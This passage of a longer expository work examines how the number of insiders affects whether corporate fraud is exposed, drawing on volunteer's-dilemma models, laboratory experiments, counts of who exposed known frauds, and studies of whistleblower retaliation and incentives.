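| 2 | 10% | 75% |
| 5 | 23% | 58% |
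| 10 | 40% | 54% |
| 14 | 51% | 53% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |

When few people are willing to speak up, extra witnesses at first help a great deal because each may be someone who will. From the fifteenth witness on, the willing begin to rely on one another, and more witnesses add almost nothing. The independent-leak formula, by contrast, gives a 99 percent chance that the fraud is revealed when 100 witnesses each have a 5 percent chance of revealing it. When most people are willing to speak up, adding a second witness lowers the chance of detection from 90 to 75 percent.

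As the number of witnesses grows, the probability that at least one speaks up always approaches 1 − c/b, where c is what a willing witness loses by speaking and b is what they gain. In a large group, someone speaks up about 90 percent of the time if c is a tenth of b, and about 10 percent of the time if c is nine tenths of b. In the model, then, whether a widely known secret gets reported depends much more on what witnesses lose by speaking than on the exact number of insiders.

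### Testing the model in Hamburg

Campos-Mercade tested these predictions on 378 subjects at the University of Hamburg. Each recipient started with nothing and was matched with one, two or three deciders, who each started with €10 and could pay €3. If at least one decider paid, the recipient got €5, regardless of how many others paid. Everyone made decisions in nine rounds without learning the results, and one randomly chosen round counted for real money.

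Over all rounds, subjects paid 56 percent of the time as the only decider, 43 percent with one other decider and 36 percent with two others. This is a clear bystander effect, but the fall was too small to hurt the recipient on average. If the decisions are treated as independent, the recipient's chance of being paid rises from 56 percent with one decider to about 68 percent with two and 74 percent with three. With two deciders, the recipient would have done worse than with one only if each decider had paid less than 34 percent of the time.

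These averages mix groups of different kinds, and the model predicts different results for them. Campos-Mercade labelled subjects as moral if they had paid when alone in the first stage. He then sorted deciders into pools of six, some mostly moral (5.1 moral members on average) and some mostly immoral (about 1.5), and told them how many members of their pool had paid. Alone, moral subjects paid about 85 percent of the time in either kind of pool, so knowing the company they were in did not change how much they cared about the recipient. It did change what they did when others could pay:

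| Deciders | Moral subjects who paid, mostly immoral pool | Moral subjects who paid, mostly moral pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 85% | about 85% |
| 2 | 69% | 52% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% |

In a final stage, subjects chose in advance what they would do for every possible make-up of their pool. If only one of the six members was moral, the recipient's chance was 19 percentage points higher with two deciders than with one, and 29 points higher with three. If all six were moral, it was 18 points lower with two deciders than with one, and 9 points lower with three. The effect of adding deciders changed from positive to negative when about five of the six members were moral.

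The experiment changed only people's expectation that others would act, so it is good evidence that this expectation makes them hold back. It also suggests that a second witness helps less in a workplace full of conscientious people than in a cynical one. Campos-Mercade draws that conclusion for companies, but adds that where few employees would risk retaliation, several witnesses are more likely than one to produce a report.

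### Eighty studies of bystanders

Campos-Mercade then returned to the bystander research, using data from a 2011 review by Peter Fischer and colleagues. In 80 studies, he could compare the chance that a lone person helped with the chance that at least one member of a group did. The lone person was more likely to help in 32 studies and the group in 48. Groups tended to do better where lone people seldom helped, and worse where lone people nearly always helped. The two did about equally well when lone people helped about 80% of the time, close to the five in six from Hamburg.

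He warns against relying too heavily on this pattern, because chance alone would produce some of it. The rate at which lone subjects helped appears on both sides of the comparison, so a study in which they happened to help unusually often will also make the group look unusually weak. The Hamburg experiment avoids this problem because he classified people by one decision and measured the outcome with other decisions.

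The value 0.8 is not a constant. In the model, the crossover for two witnesses is 1 − (c/b)², which is 75 percent when c/b is 0.5 and 36 percent when c/b is 0.8. If even willing employees would lose a lot by speaking, a second witness can do harm even when well under half of all employees would speak alone.

### Why large groups do better than the theory predicts

Game theory predicts individual behavior in these experiments better than it predicts group outcomes. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, ran the game with a range of group sizes. Each player volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, which is the opposite of the prediction. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* describes this as the typical result of such experiments. Campos-Mercade's work shows some signs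 of the same pattern. In his all-moral pools, three deciders did better than two, although he had not planned to compare those sizes. In the bystander studies, holding fixed the rate at which people helped when alone, each extra bystander improved the group's relative performance by about 8 percentage points.

Goeree and colleagues attribute the result to noise in people's choices. People usually, but not always, choose what suits them best, so in a big group somebody is likely to volunteer even when silence would suit her better. A small extension of the model shows how much this could matter for a company. Suppose that one insider in a hundred will talk whatever the others do, out of principle, anger or carelessness, and that c/b is 0.5 for the remaining willing insiders. Up to about 70 insiders, the chance of a leak stays near 50 percent, because the insiders who weigh their choice speak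 less as the others become more numerous. Beyond that, the insiders who talk regardless are enough on their own to raise it. With 200 insiders it is 87 percent, the same as the independent-leak formula gives for a leak rate of 1 percent.

Diffusion of responsibility can hide the effect of the number of insiders on detection in groups of a few dozen without removing it in groups of hundreds. The exception is a company with no insider who would speak up whatever the others did.

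Working adults may also respond less to group size than the theory assumes. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people through an online labour market to rate forum comments for hate speech. They then asked teams of 3, 30 or 300 workers for a volunteer to rate another batch. If at least one member volunteered, everyone in the team received a bonus of €0.90. Volunteering rates were between 51 and 55 percent at all three team sizes.

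The work was a burden, since among people whose pay depended only on their own choice, 68 percent volunteered with the bonus and 27 percent without it. Sharing the job with others reduced volunteering from 68 to about 53 percent, whether there were two others or 299. Workers had noticed the size of the team, which about 93 percent could recall. In a further experiment, Hillenbrand and colleagues told workers that their decision had no importance beyond the money, and group size mattered again.

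Reporting a fraud also has a purpose beyond money, so this result is encouraging for detection. If half of all witnesses spoke regardless of how many there were, few frauds with ten witnesses would stay secret for long. But the workers were rating comments, so they didn't risk dismissal as employees who report fraud do. They were also more likely to volunteer if they thought somebody else would, the opposite of what the volunteer's dilemma predicts. In a company, the same tendency could work against detection, because employees who expected their colleagues to stay silent would stay silent too, and adding insiders would not help.

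### Whether the whistleblower gains

The deciders in Hamburg gained nothing by helping the recipient, who was a stranger. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, compared this kind of unselfish motive with self-interest in a whistleblowing game. A proposer divides a pot of money among several responders, who can reject an offer. Only the proposer and one or two of the responders, the insiders, know how big the pot is. The other responders, the outsiders, must guess whether a small offer is stingy or reflects a small pot. An insider can pay to reveal the pot's size.

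An insider gains by revealing the pot's size when it is small, because outsiders who know the pot is small will not reject an offer that only seems unfair. When the pot is large, the insider gains nothing by revealing its size, and only concern for the outsiders could motivate her. When just one insider could speak, close to 60 percent did so, whether the pot was small or large. When a second insider could also speak, the rate fell to 20 percent for large pots but did not fall for small ones, even though an insider would have saved money by letting the other speak.

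If the two insiders decided independently, the chance that at least one of them revealed a large pot was about 36 percent, compared with 60 percent for a single insider. For a small pot, the chance was about 84 percent. Adding a second insider therefore reduced detection by about 24 percentage points when motives were altruistic and increased it by about the same amount when they were not.

Campos-Mercade's model can reproduce both results. If 60 percent of people are willing to speak and c/b is 0.8, each of two insiders speaks 20 percent of the time. If c/b is 0.4 or less, willing people always speak. On this reading, insiders were just as prone to rely on each other in both cases, but with small pots too much was at stake to risk the other staying silent. The fit doesn't test the model, because these values of c/b were chosen to match the results.

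Grimm, Choo and colleagues (2016) concluded in an earlier version, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility*, that policy should ensure potential whistleblowers see a gain for their own group. Consistent with this, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found in another laboratory experiment, reported in *Whistleblowing*, that insiders were more likely to report misconduct that harmed them. Rewards also increased reporting, and fines for insiders who kept quiet increased it most.

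For the same number of witnesses, this makes fraud by a company harder to detect than fraud against it. An embezzler's colleagues may gain from stopping him, since he is stealing from the firm that pays them. At the battery company, customers with overheating packs gain from exposure, while the insiders could lose their jobs if sales stop. These insiders are in a worse position than those with a large pot, because they could lose far more than a small fee by speaking up. Evidence from outside the laboratory is needed to show whether real rewards can change this.

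### Experiments with managers and employees

Few experiments with working people vary how many others know of a fraud. Brink, Eller and Gan (2015), in *Reporting Fraud*, tested how managers' willingness to report a fraudulent act changed when other employees knew about it. When the evidence was strong, managers were more likely to report the fraud if only they knew about it, but when the evidence was weak, whether others knew made no difference. The managers' sense of personal responsibility explained the effect, as the theory of diffusion of responsibility suggests.

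The presence of other witnesses reduced reporting when the evidence was strong. This is a problem for fraud detection because strong evidence makes a report likely to succeed. The effect may not have appeared with weak evidence because a manager in that position expects nobody else to report, so she can't leave it to them. Another possibility is that colleagues who share her suspicion can back her up, which would offset the diffusion of responsibility. The experiment compared having other witnesses with having none, so it doesn't show whether twenty would reduce reporting more than two.

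In *The voice bystander effect* (2019), Hussain, Shu and colleagues studied a wider range of workplace problems that staff might bring to their managers. When more employees knew about a problem, each felt less responsible for raising it. The evidence came from a survey at a large American company, a laboratory experiment with students and a written scenario for working adults. According to Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), the three studies had 132, 163 and 440 participants. The results held after controlling for whether people felt safe to speak and thought speaking would achieve anything.

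Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where a person's colleagues generally got on well with the boss, and their studies supported this. An employee can reasonably leave a problem to colleagues who have influence with the manager. In a company where no one has that influence, she has less reason to wait for others to speak up, but she may also have less reason to think anyone will listen.

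The result is weaker for actual misconduct. Oc and Kouchaki (2023), in *The More the Merrier*, asked 228 American employees to recall an ethical breach they had seen in their own work group during the past year. For every ten extra people in the group, employees who managed no one felt less entitled to raise the matter, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, while managers felt slightly more entitled. Group size had no direct effect on whether people spoke up, though feeling entitled to speak made it more likely.

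The number of people who know may still matter despite this result, because Oc and Kouchaki counted everyone in the work group, including people who may have known nothing, and treated talking to a colleague as breaking silence. Their finding about managers suggests that people with formal responsibility are less inclined to leave things to others, but in a fraud that senior managers direct, some of those people are participants.

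### Retaliation, loyalty and talk among colleagues

People's choices for a few euros, or their answers about hypothetical cases, may not predict what they would do with a career at stake. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, distinguishes intending to blow the whistle from actually doing so, and says the two may have different causes. He also notes that many studies survey students, or employees of only one or a few companies.

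In Campos-Mercade's model, retaliation raises c, so fewer people are willing to speak, and those who remain willing have more to gain by waiting for someone else. If fear of dismissal leaves 2 percent of witnesses willing and c/b is 0.9, the chance that anyone speaks rises to 11 percent with six witnesses and then stops rising. A large c therefore makes a second or third witness useful, but it also lowers the maximum chance that anyone speaks.

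The cost of speaking up may depend on the number of insiders. In Hamburg it was €3 whether one person could pay or three. In a company, a sole insider cannot leak anonymously because management will know who did it, whereas one of forty may escape suspicion. If hiding in a crowd reduces c/b from 0.5 to 0.2, the ceiling for a large group rises from 50 to 80 percent. This effect works against diffusion of responsibility, and none of these experiments measures it.

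Colleagues can also respond to a report, unlike anonymous players who never meet again. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models this response in hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. One person sees a violation and decides whether to report it. Managers, who cannot observe how serious it is, decide whether to uphold the report, and a large group of colleagues choose whether to support the whistleblower, desert her or help drive her out. The other people in this model are therefore more than potential substitutes for the whistleblower, because they affect how much reporting harms her. An employee who expects her colleagues to put loyalty to the team first may fear them as much as her boss.

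The model also allows each witness only one decision, whereas insiders in a real fraud can reconsider over time. An employee who sees the falsified tests continue for six months learns that nobody has reported them effectively. She may then decide that it is up to her to report them, or she may conclude that her colleagues see nothing wrong.

Finally, colleagues can talk to each other before anyone reports, which could help or hinder detection. Campos-Mercade's solution assumes that witnesses cannot agree on who should speak. If they could, one volunteer would be enough and the others would have no reason to hold back. But they could also agree to say nothing. Simeon Schudy, who has studied dishonesty in groups, warns in an article from the American Association for Physician Leadership about groups whose members can communicate only with each other. He recommends ensuring that someone in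 every group has an incentive to act ethically, since more arguments for honesty make a group less likely to lie. An internal auditor with a duty to report could fill that role, unless the fraud's organisers have kept the auditor from finding out.

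## Counts of who exposed known frauds

In laboratory games, people hold back when others also know. To find out how often somebody at a real company speaks up anyway, researchers have gone through known frauds and recorded who exposed each one.

### Who exposed 216 frauds at large American companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) is the best-known count. It covers alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The NBER summarised an early draft from 2007.

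The economists started with shareholder lawsuits. When an American company's share price drops sharply, law firms look almost automatically for grounds to sue on behalf of its shareholders, so few frauds big enough to move the price escape a suit. Many of these suits have no merit, and the economists spent most of their effort discarding them. Of 2,171 suits, they kept the 501 involving American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and suits over wrongdoing by others, such as the banks that sold the company's shares. That left 230. They removed another 14 because the company could not have known the bad news when it made the optimistic statement that shareholders sued over.

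The economists read about 800 news articles for each of the remaining 216 cases to find out who had prompted the exposure. A research assistant and at least one of the economists coded every case separately, and the economists coded them all again a year later. Share prices fell by an average of 20 percent in the two days around the dates they picked, so they seem to have usually identified when the market learned of the fraud.

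The press called Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but the economists credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper had questioned Enron's accounting eight months before any employee blew the whistle, according to the 2007 NBER draft.

In 64 of the 216 cases (30 percent), the company's own management or board revealed the fraud first, for example in a press release. Most of these revelations followed a change of managers or a financial crisis. The economists excluded these 64 cases because they wanted to know who exposes fraud when a company's internal controls fail. The table covers the other 152. Its last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger settlements and fines.

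| Who exposed the fraud first | Cases | Share | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Journalists and academic publications | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| External auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
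| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Employees exposed more of these frauds than any other group, but still only one in six. External auditors and the SEC, who are supposed to police company accounts, together exposed 26, the same number as employees. When cases are weighted by company size, journalists rank first, probably because a story about a famous company helps a journalist's career more than one about an obscure company.

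The figure for short sellers is the least certain. News coverage identified only five of them. Short sellers have good reason to hide, since companies may sue them or cut them off from information, so the economists looked for signs of them in trading data. They reassigned another 17 cases to short sellers because bets against the company had risen far above the previous year's level in the three months before exposure. Heavy short selling suggests that somebody suspected trouble, but an employee may have tipped off the trader.

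Employees may also have tipped off some of the journalists who were credited with exposing frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales credited a newspaper only if its story mentioned no source, named or unnamed, but a reporter protecting an employee might not have mentioned her at all. They accept that secret tips would make their figure for employees too low. When they kept only the 112 cases with the clearest evidence, employees accounted for 19 percent.

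The NBER's abstract still gives a different 19 percent, which is the employees' share of cases in the 2007 draft. The draft's percentages imply 30 employee cases out of 156, in a sample of 230 frauds. The published version has a smaller sample and 26 employee cases, which at first made up 18.3 percent of 142. The search for hidden short sellers then moved ten cases out of the management category, which raised the total to 152 and lowered the employees' share to 17.1 percent, although the number of employee cases was still 26.

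### Which employees spoke

Dyck, Morse and Zingales list the employees they credit with exposing frauds, with their jobs where known. Of the 26 entries, eight are people in finance or accounting, from staff merging the books of a newly acquired firm to a chief financial officer. Five are senior people in other roles, including a chief executive who had recently taken the job. Two are middle managers and one is a management trainee. Five are engineers, doctors, maintenance workers and a trade union. The other five have no job listed.

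So at least half of them were senior or worked with the accounts, although such people are a small minority of any large company's staff. This fits the idea that few employees know enough to reveal a fraud. Others discovered wrongdoing through technical work. An engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities encountered misconduct by management while trying to maintain safety standards, much as the battery technician might.

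Some of the 26 had taken part in the frauds they exposed. A vice president of the healthcare company HealthSouth exposed its fraud, and a court later sentenced him to 27 months in prison. Dyck, Morse and Zingales think the wish to avoid legal liability played a part in about a third of the cases where they knew the employee's name.

Ten of the 26 entries give no name. Among employees whose names came out, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure, or had lost much of their responsibility. This figure includes the HealthSouth vice president and the new chief executive, who resigned while forcing his company to admit its misconduct, so it does not measure retaliation alone. But insiders who expected to suffer most presumably said nothing, so what happened to those who spoke may be milder than what the others feared.

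Employees also exposed frauds late, after a median of 1.4 years, compared with 1.2 years for all 152 cases and about nine months for those that analysts exposed. Employees may wait a long time before speaking up, or learn of a fraud only when it is well under way. Another possibility is that analysts quickly catch the frauds that show up in public figures, leaving the better hidden ones for employees to expose.

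### Rewards in healthcare

The False Claims Act, an American law, lets a person who exposes a fraud against the federal government collect 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers. This matters most in industries that bill the government heavily, such as healthcare. Three successful claims in the sample brought rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41 percent) and 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14 percent). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

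Dyck, Morse and Zingales tested other explanations for the healthcare effect. A smaller proportion of suits failed the tests for merit in healthcare (13 of 30) than elsewhere (272 of 471), which suggests that large rewards were not tempting employees to invent frauds. Regulated industries as a whole showed no such effect, so a stronger sense of duty to report in those industries is unlikely to explain it. Employees were less likely to be the first to expose a fraud in industries with more layers of management, perhaps because fewer of the staff could see what executives did. Healthcare companies might have fewer layers, but allowing for the number of layers did not shrink the healthcare effect.

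The size of the effect is still uncertain because there are only seven cases and the employees' share depends on how many frauds other groups expose. Analysts and short sellers exposed only one of the healthcare frauds but 42 of the others. Without those two groups, employees exposed 44 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 20 percent elsewhere, so the ratio falls from about three to about two. Also, not every healthcare employee spoke up for a reward, since the HealthSouth vice president filed no claim for one.

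### How employers detect fraud by their own staff

Unlike those shareholder suits, which were over what the company and its managers had done, occupational fraud has the employer as its victim, and the employer usually wants to know about it. Tips led to detection in 43 percent of the 2,402 cases in the ACFE's 2026 survey, and employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so employee tips led to detection in about 24 percent of all cases.

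That figure is approximate because some tips belong to more than one category, as the shares for different kinds of tipster add up to 110 percent. Anonymous tips made up 14 percent, and some of these must have come from employees. If they all did, and none were already counted as employee tips, the employee total would rise to about 30 percent of cases. Customers supplied 21 percent of tips and suppliers 11 percent, so outsiders who deal with a company also come across a good deal of fraud inside it.

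| How the employer first detected the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Document examination | 5% |
| Account reconciliation | 5% |
| Accident | 4% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% |
| External audit | 2% |
| Surveillance | 2% |
| Notification by police | 2% |
| Confession | 1% |
| Other | 5% |

Employees detect many frauds even when nobody sends a tip. Internal auditors, managers and bookkeepers usually carry out the audits, reviews, document checks and reconciliations that together uncovered 38 percent of cases. With employee tips included, the total is about 62 percent. External auditors first detected only 2 percent.

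A tip requires somebody who already knows or suspects something and decides to report it, but an internal auditor can find a false invoice without any prior knowledge of the fraud. Her chance of finding it depends on how many people check the books and how well they do it, and very little on how many colleagues were keeping the secret. Diffusion of responsibility is also less of a problem for her, because checking is her job.

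In organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud, frauds ran for a median of 11 months and cost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 in organisations without one. Hotlines probably explain only part of this difference, because organisations that set them up are likely to take other precautions as well.

The figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) mostly measure how frauds were detected, rather than who exposed them publicly. Victims referred 54 percent of the cases to law enforcement, and many of the rest may never have become public. An employee whose tip ended an embezzlement that stayed private would appear in the ACFE's figures but not in a study based on news reports.

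### SEC awards and insiders who speak later

The SEC's whistleblower programme pays for information that leads to large penalties, but its yearly totals are a poor guide to the number of insiders who expose fraud. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) gives awards of more than $255 million to 47 people. The next year 48 people received awards, but Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers* puts the total at little more than $60 million, in 31 enforcement actions. Awards then more than doubled in fiscal 2026, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

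Swings in the SEC's whistleblower award totals reflect the size of the cases more than the behaviour of employees, because the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. The totals also do not separate insiders from outsiders. Both a company's bookkeeper and an outside analyst who works out from public filings that its profits are impossible may qualify for an award.

The share of award claims granted also changes from year to year. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* calculates that the SEC granted about 16 percent of the claims it finally decided in fiscal 2025, down from 35 percent the year before. Some of the 275 people it turned down in 2025 may have reported a real fraud that the SEC already knew about, so a lower success rate does not necessarily mean that fewer insiders came forward or that their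 reports were less accurate.

Insiders can also help expose a fraud after someone else has raised the alarm, but a count of first detectors omits that help. The 2007 NBER draft describes how this happened at Enron. A hedge fund manager noticed the Texas article, studied the accounts, bet against the shares and tipped off a reporter at *Fortune*. Another short seller tipped off a financial website. These outsiders could only ask how Enron made its money. Documents from sources close to the company helped to answer that question, and two other *Wall Street Journal* reporters, who usually get the credit for uncovering the fraud, drew on them. The count still records Enron as one case for the media and none for employees.

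A second or third insider may be more useful than the first to an investigator with an open case. In the tax model, a single employee who hands over the true books provides all the evidence needed. Real investigations often begin with weaker evidence, such as an odd ratio in the accounts, and need people who can explain it. The 17 percent therefore measures only how often employees start the exposure of a fraud, not how often they help complete it.

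### Why the shares differ

Employees account for 17 percent of one count and 24 percent of the other, which looks like rough agreement. Much of it is an accident of what each figure leaves out. The same two sets of cases can yield very different numbers:

| Who counts as the detector | Which cases count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Large-company frauds, except those that management or the board revealed | 17% |
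| Employees | All 216 large-company frauds | 12% |
| Employees, management or the board | All 216 large-company frauds | 42% |
| Employees who gave tips | All ACFE cases | 24% |
| Employees who gave tips | ACFE cases, except those found through audits, reviews and other routine checks by staff | 38% |
| Employees who gave tips or made those checks | All ACFE cases | 62% |

When both counts include all cases, employee tips account for 24 percent of the ACFE's cases, about twice the 12 percent that employees exposed at large companies. The kind of fraud probably explains a good part of this difference, since it is easier to report embezzlement to an employer than to report the employer's own false accounts.

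The kind of fraud also affects who exposes it. Companies had to correct their accounts in 88 percent of the cases that auditors exposed and in all of those that the SEC exposed, compared with 62 percent for employees and 43 percent for analysts. In the 2007 draft, journalists, industry regulators and employees exposed most of the cases that involved managers enriching themselves or other illegal acts, while analysts exposed none. A sample made up only of accounting fraud would therefore overstate the share of all fraud that auditors expose. An industry regulator or an employee is more likely than an auditor to expose something like the faked battery test, because the company's accounts could still be correct.

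Company size matters because analysts, short sellers and reporters follow large companies much more closely than small ones. The median company in the large-company study had a market value of about $3.5 billion. Dyck, Morse and Zingales compare that study's sample with two samples of smaller firms, whose median values were between $200 million and $300 million. The company itself was the source of the news in about a third of the large-company cases. Among firms that had corrected their published accounts, the figure was between 49 and 58 percent, and among firms that the SEC had punished it was 71 percent. The difference is partly due to the fact that a company that corrects its accounts has to announce the correction itself. Even so, fewer outsiders look for fraud at small firms, so detection there probably depends more on insiders.

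A group's share of exposures can also change even if nobody has become more or less willing to speak. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules for auditors and gave whistleblowers some protection against dismissal. Afterwards, the auditors' share of exposures at large companies rose from 6 to 24 percent, while the employees' share fell from 18 to 13 percent. This fall doesn't show that the protection failed, because a larger share for auditors leaves a smaller share for everyone else. Without the auditors' cases, the employees' share fell from 20 to 17 percent, and the second figure is based on only five employees.

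The count shows who exposed each fraud first but not how close anyone else was to exposing it, so the 17 percent is not the share of frauds that would have stayed hidden if every employee had kept quiet. Some of those 26 frauds would have come out a few months later through a journalist or a bankruptcy, and some frauds in the other rows may have depended on a secret tip from an employee.

### The insiders who stayed silent

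In 126 of the 152 cases, someone other than an employee exposed the fraud first. Dyck, Morse and Zingales doubt that many frauds can take place without several employees knowing about them, and often helping. If they are right, hundreds of employees at these companies could have spoken first but did not, though nobody counted them.

The data cannot yield a per-person leak rate without the number of insiders in each fraud. If each of the 216 frauds had five insiders among the employees, then 26 of 1,080 insiders, or 2.4 percent, were the first to expose the fraud. The published figures are equally consistent with 20 insiders per fraud, which would make the rate 0.6 percent, and with 100, which would make it 0.12 percent.

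Silence is hard to define in this kind of data. An employee who complained to her manager and got nowhere looks the same as one who never said a word, and so does one who called a regulator the day after a newspaper broke the story. The count also excludes frauds that never became public, whether they stayed hidden or an employee persuaded the board to stop them quietly. It therefore leaves out some of the most successful reports as well as many of the failures.

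The ACFE's figures have the same gap, because they count perpetrators but not witnesses. An employee tip could come from the only witness or from one of thirty, and the figures would not show which.

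## Natural experiments on employees' reasons to speak and on undetected fraud

Counts of known frauds don't measure how many insiders kept secrets that never came out. An accounting scandal in late 2001 brought much closer scrutiny to one group of American companies than to the rest. Dyck, Morse and Zingales used this difference to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden.

### Arthur Andersen's former clients

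Arthur Andersen audited about one in five large listed American companies, including Enron. When the Enron scandal broke, suspicion fell on Andersen's other clients. Andersen collapsed, and those clients had to hire new auditors, who did not want to become responsible for somebody else's fraud. Journalists and short sellers also searched these companies for similar frauds.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Managers could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny when they started these frauds, so it cannot have deterred them.

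The estimate rests on two assumptions. One is that fraud was equally common in both groups before the scandal. The other is that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. If both hold, the share of frauds that normally come to light is

Pr(caught | F) = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught

Suppose that 6 percent of the former clients get caught, but only 2 percent of the other companies. Fraud was equally common in both groups, so 6 percent of the other companies must also have committed it, and only a third of their frauds came to light. The actual results depended on the measure of misconduct:

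| Measure of misconduct | Cases in both groups | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors detected | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections of published accounts, except for clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement over false accounts | 59 | 52% |

The best estimate is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. It combines only the first two rows, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but not, for example, a secret price-fixing deal. Combining all four rows gives 38 percent.

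The assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups holds up fairly well. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no more suspicious than other companies. The gap in detection also disappeared between 2004 and 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. If Andersen's clients had been more dishonest, they should have kept getting caught more often. If the scrutiny had only sped up discoveries that would have happened anyway, fewer frauds should have surfaced at these companies later.

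The assumption that every fraud came out is surely false, since about a quarter of the clients that changed firms kept the same audit partner, who had moved with them. If the scrutiny exposed only 80 percent of frauds at former Andersen clients, the normal detection rate falls from 33 to about 27 percent. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper limit. But nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections to accounts that were merely debatable, which would make the normal detection rate look lower than it was. Dyck and colleagues cannot rule this out because they have no evidence of intent.

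In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, gives the study's estimate that 10 percent were committing securities fraud, detected or not, with a range of 7 to 14 percent.

Employees exposed 12 percent of the 216 frauds in the 2010 count. If between a third and a half of all such frauds come to light, employees expose only about 4 to 6 percent of them. This estimate is rough because it combines two different samples and omits reports that led a board to end a fraud quietly. Still, the number of insiders at Andersen's clients presumably did not jump in November 2001. Insiders had known about many of the frauds that surfaced but had failed, or had not tried, to expose them.

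### What happens to employees who speak

Employees may stay silent because they fear the consequences. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, followed people who had sued under the False Claims Act over fraud against the US government.

In lawsuits by 897 employees who had first complained inside their companies, 60 percent of the employees said the company had ignored them, and only 6 percent said it had opened an investigation. Thirty-seven percent said the company had fired them. Another 16 percent described harassment, 10 percent threats and 6 percent demotion, while 7 percent had quit. About one in five reported no retaliation. These are one side's accounts in a legal dispute, and employees whose companies listened had less reason to sue, so retaliation is probably less common among all employees who complain internally.

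Careers recovered better than one might expect from those figures. Dey and colleagues found 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. They spent an average of 1.1 years between jobs. Of the 89, 52 percent moved to a job at least as good as their old one, 10 percent moved to a worse one, and 21 percent became self-employed. However, people whose careers never recovered may be less likely to keep a profile on such a site.

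To measure lost income, the researchers matched 86 whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. Afterwards the whistleblowers lived in neighbourhoods where the median income was 7 to 9 percent lower, or roughly $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the difference persisted for a decade. They were no more likely than their colleagues to divorce or go bankrupt. Neighbourhood income is a crude measure, since a person who loses half her salary but stays in her house would show no loss.

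Dey and colleagues weigh this against an expected reward of about $140,000, which they calculate by multiplying the 18.5 percent chance of a settlement by the average settlement of $3.8 million and the whistleblower's usual share of 20 percent. But by the same figures, about four in five whistleblowers get nothing and the rest average about $760,000, typically after four years. An employee with a mortgage may reasonably refuse that gamble even if it pays off on average. The technician at the battery company could seek such a reward only if the company had sold its packs to the government.

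Legal protection against retaliation may not reassure employees much. In the United States, workers who suffer retaliation for raising safety problems can complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). According to Carrier Management (2022), OSHA decided 2,263 such complaints in fiscal 2021, dismissing 54 percent and finding merit in 21 percent. Employees also doubt promises of anonymity. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) cites a survey in which 59 percent of respondents believed their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously.

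### Making dismissal less costly

If the fear of losing a job keeps insiders quiet, more of them should speak when losing a job costs them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this with large increases in American unemployment benefits. Benefits differ between states, so workplaces where they have just gone up can be compared with workplaces where they have not. After an increase, employees sent OSHA more workplace safety complaints. OSHA also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were about real problems.

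A state may raise benefits when workers have other reasons to complain, such as a worsening job market. Those reasons are less likely to explain the whole effect, because it was concentrated at firms where employee relations and internal controls were weak and retaliation was more likely. But such firms may also have more hazards to report.

North Carolina provides a test in the other direction. After the recession of 2007 to 2009, it cut the level and duration of unemployment benefits and made them harder to get. The economists Dahl and Knepper studied sexual harassment complaints there, in work summarised by the research organisation Equitable Growth. They reasoned that when speaking up becomes riskier, people with weaker cases drop out first, so the share of complaints with merit should rise. That share rose by 7 percentage points, or 30 percent, relative to nearby southern states that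 had not changed their benefits. More severe harassment would produce the same pattern in these data. The result also comes from a single state, and victims of harassment have a more personal reason to complain than most witnesses of fraud.

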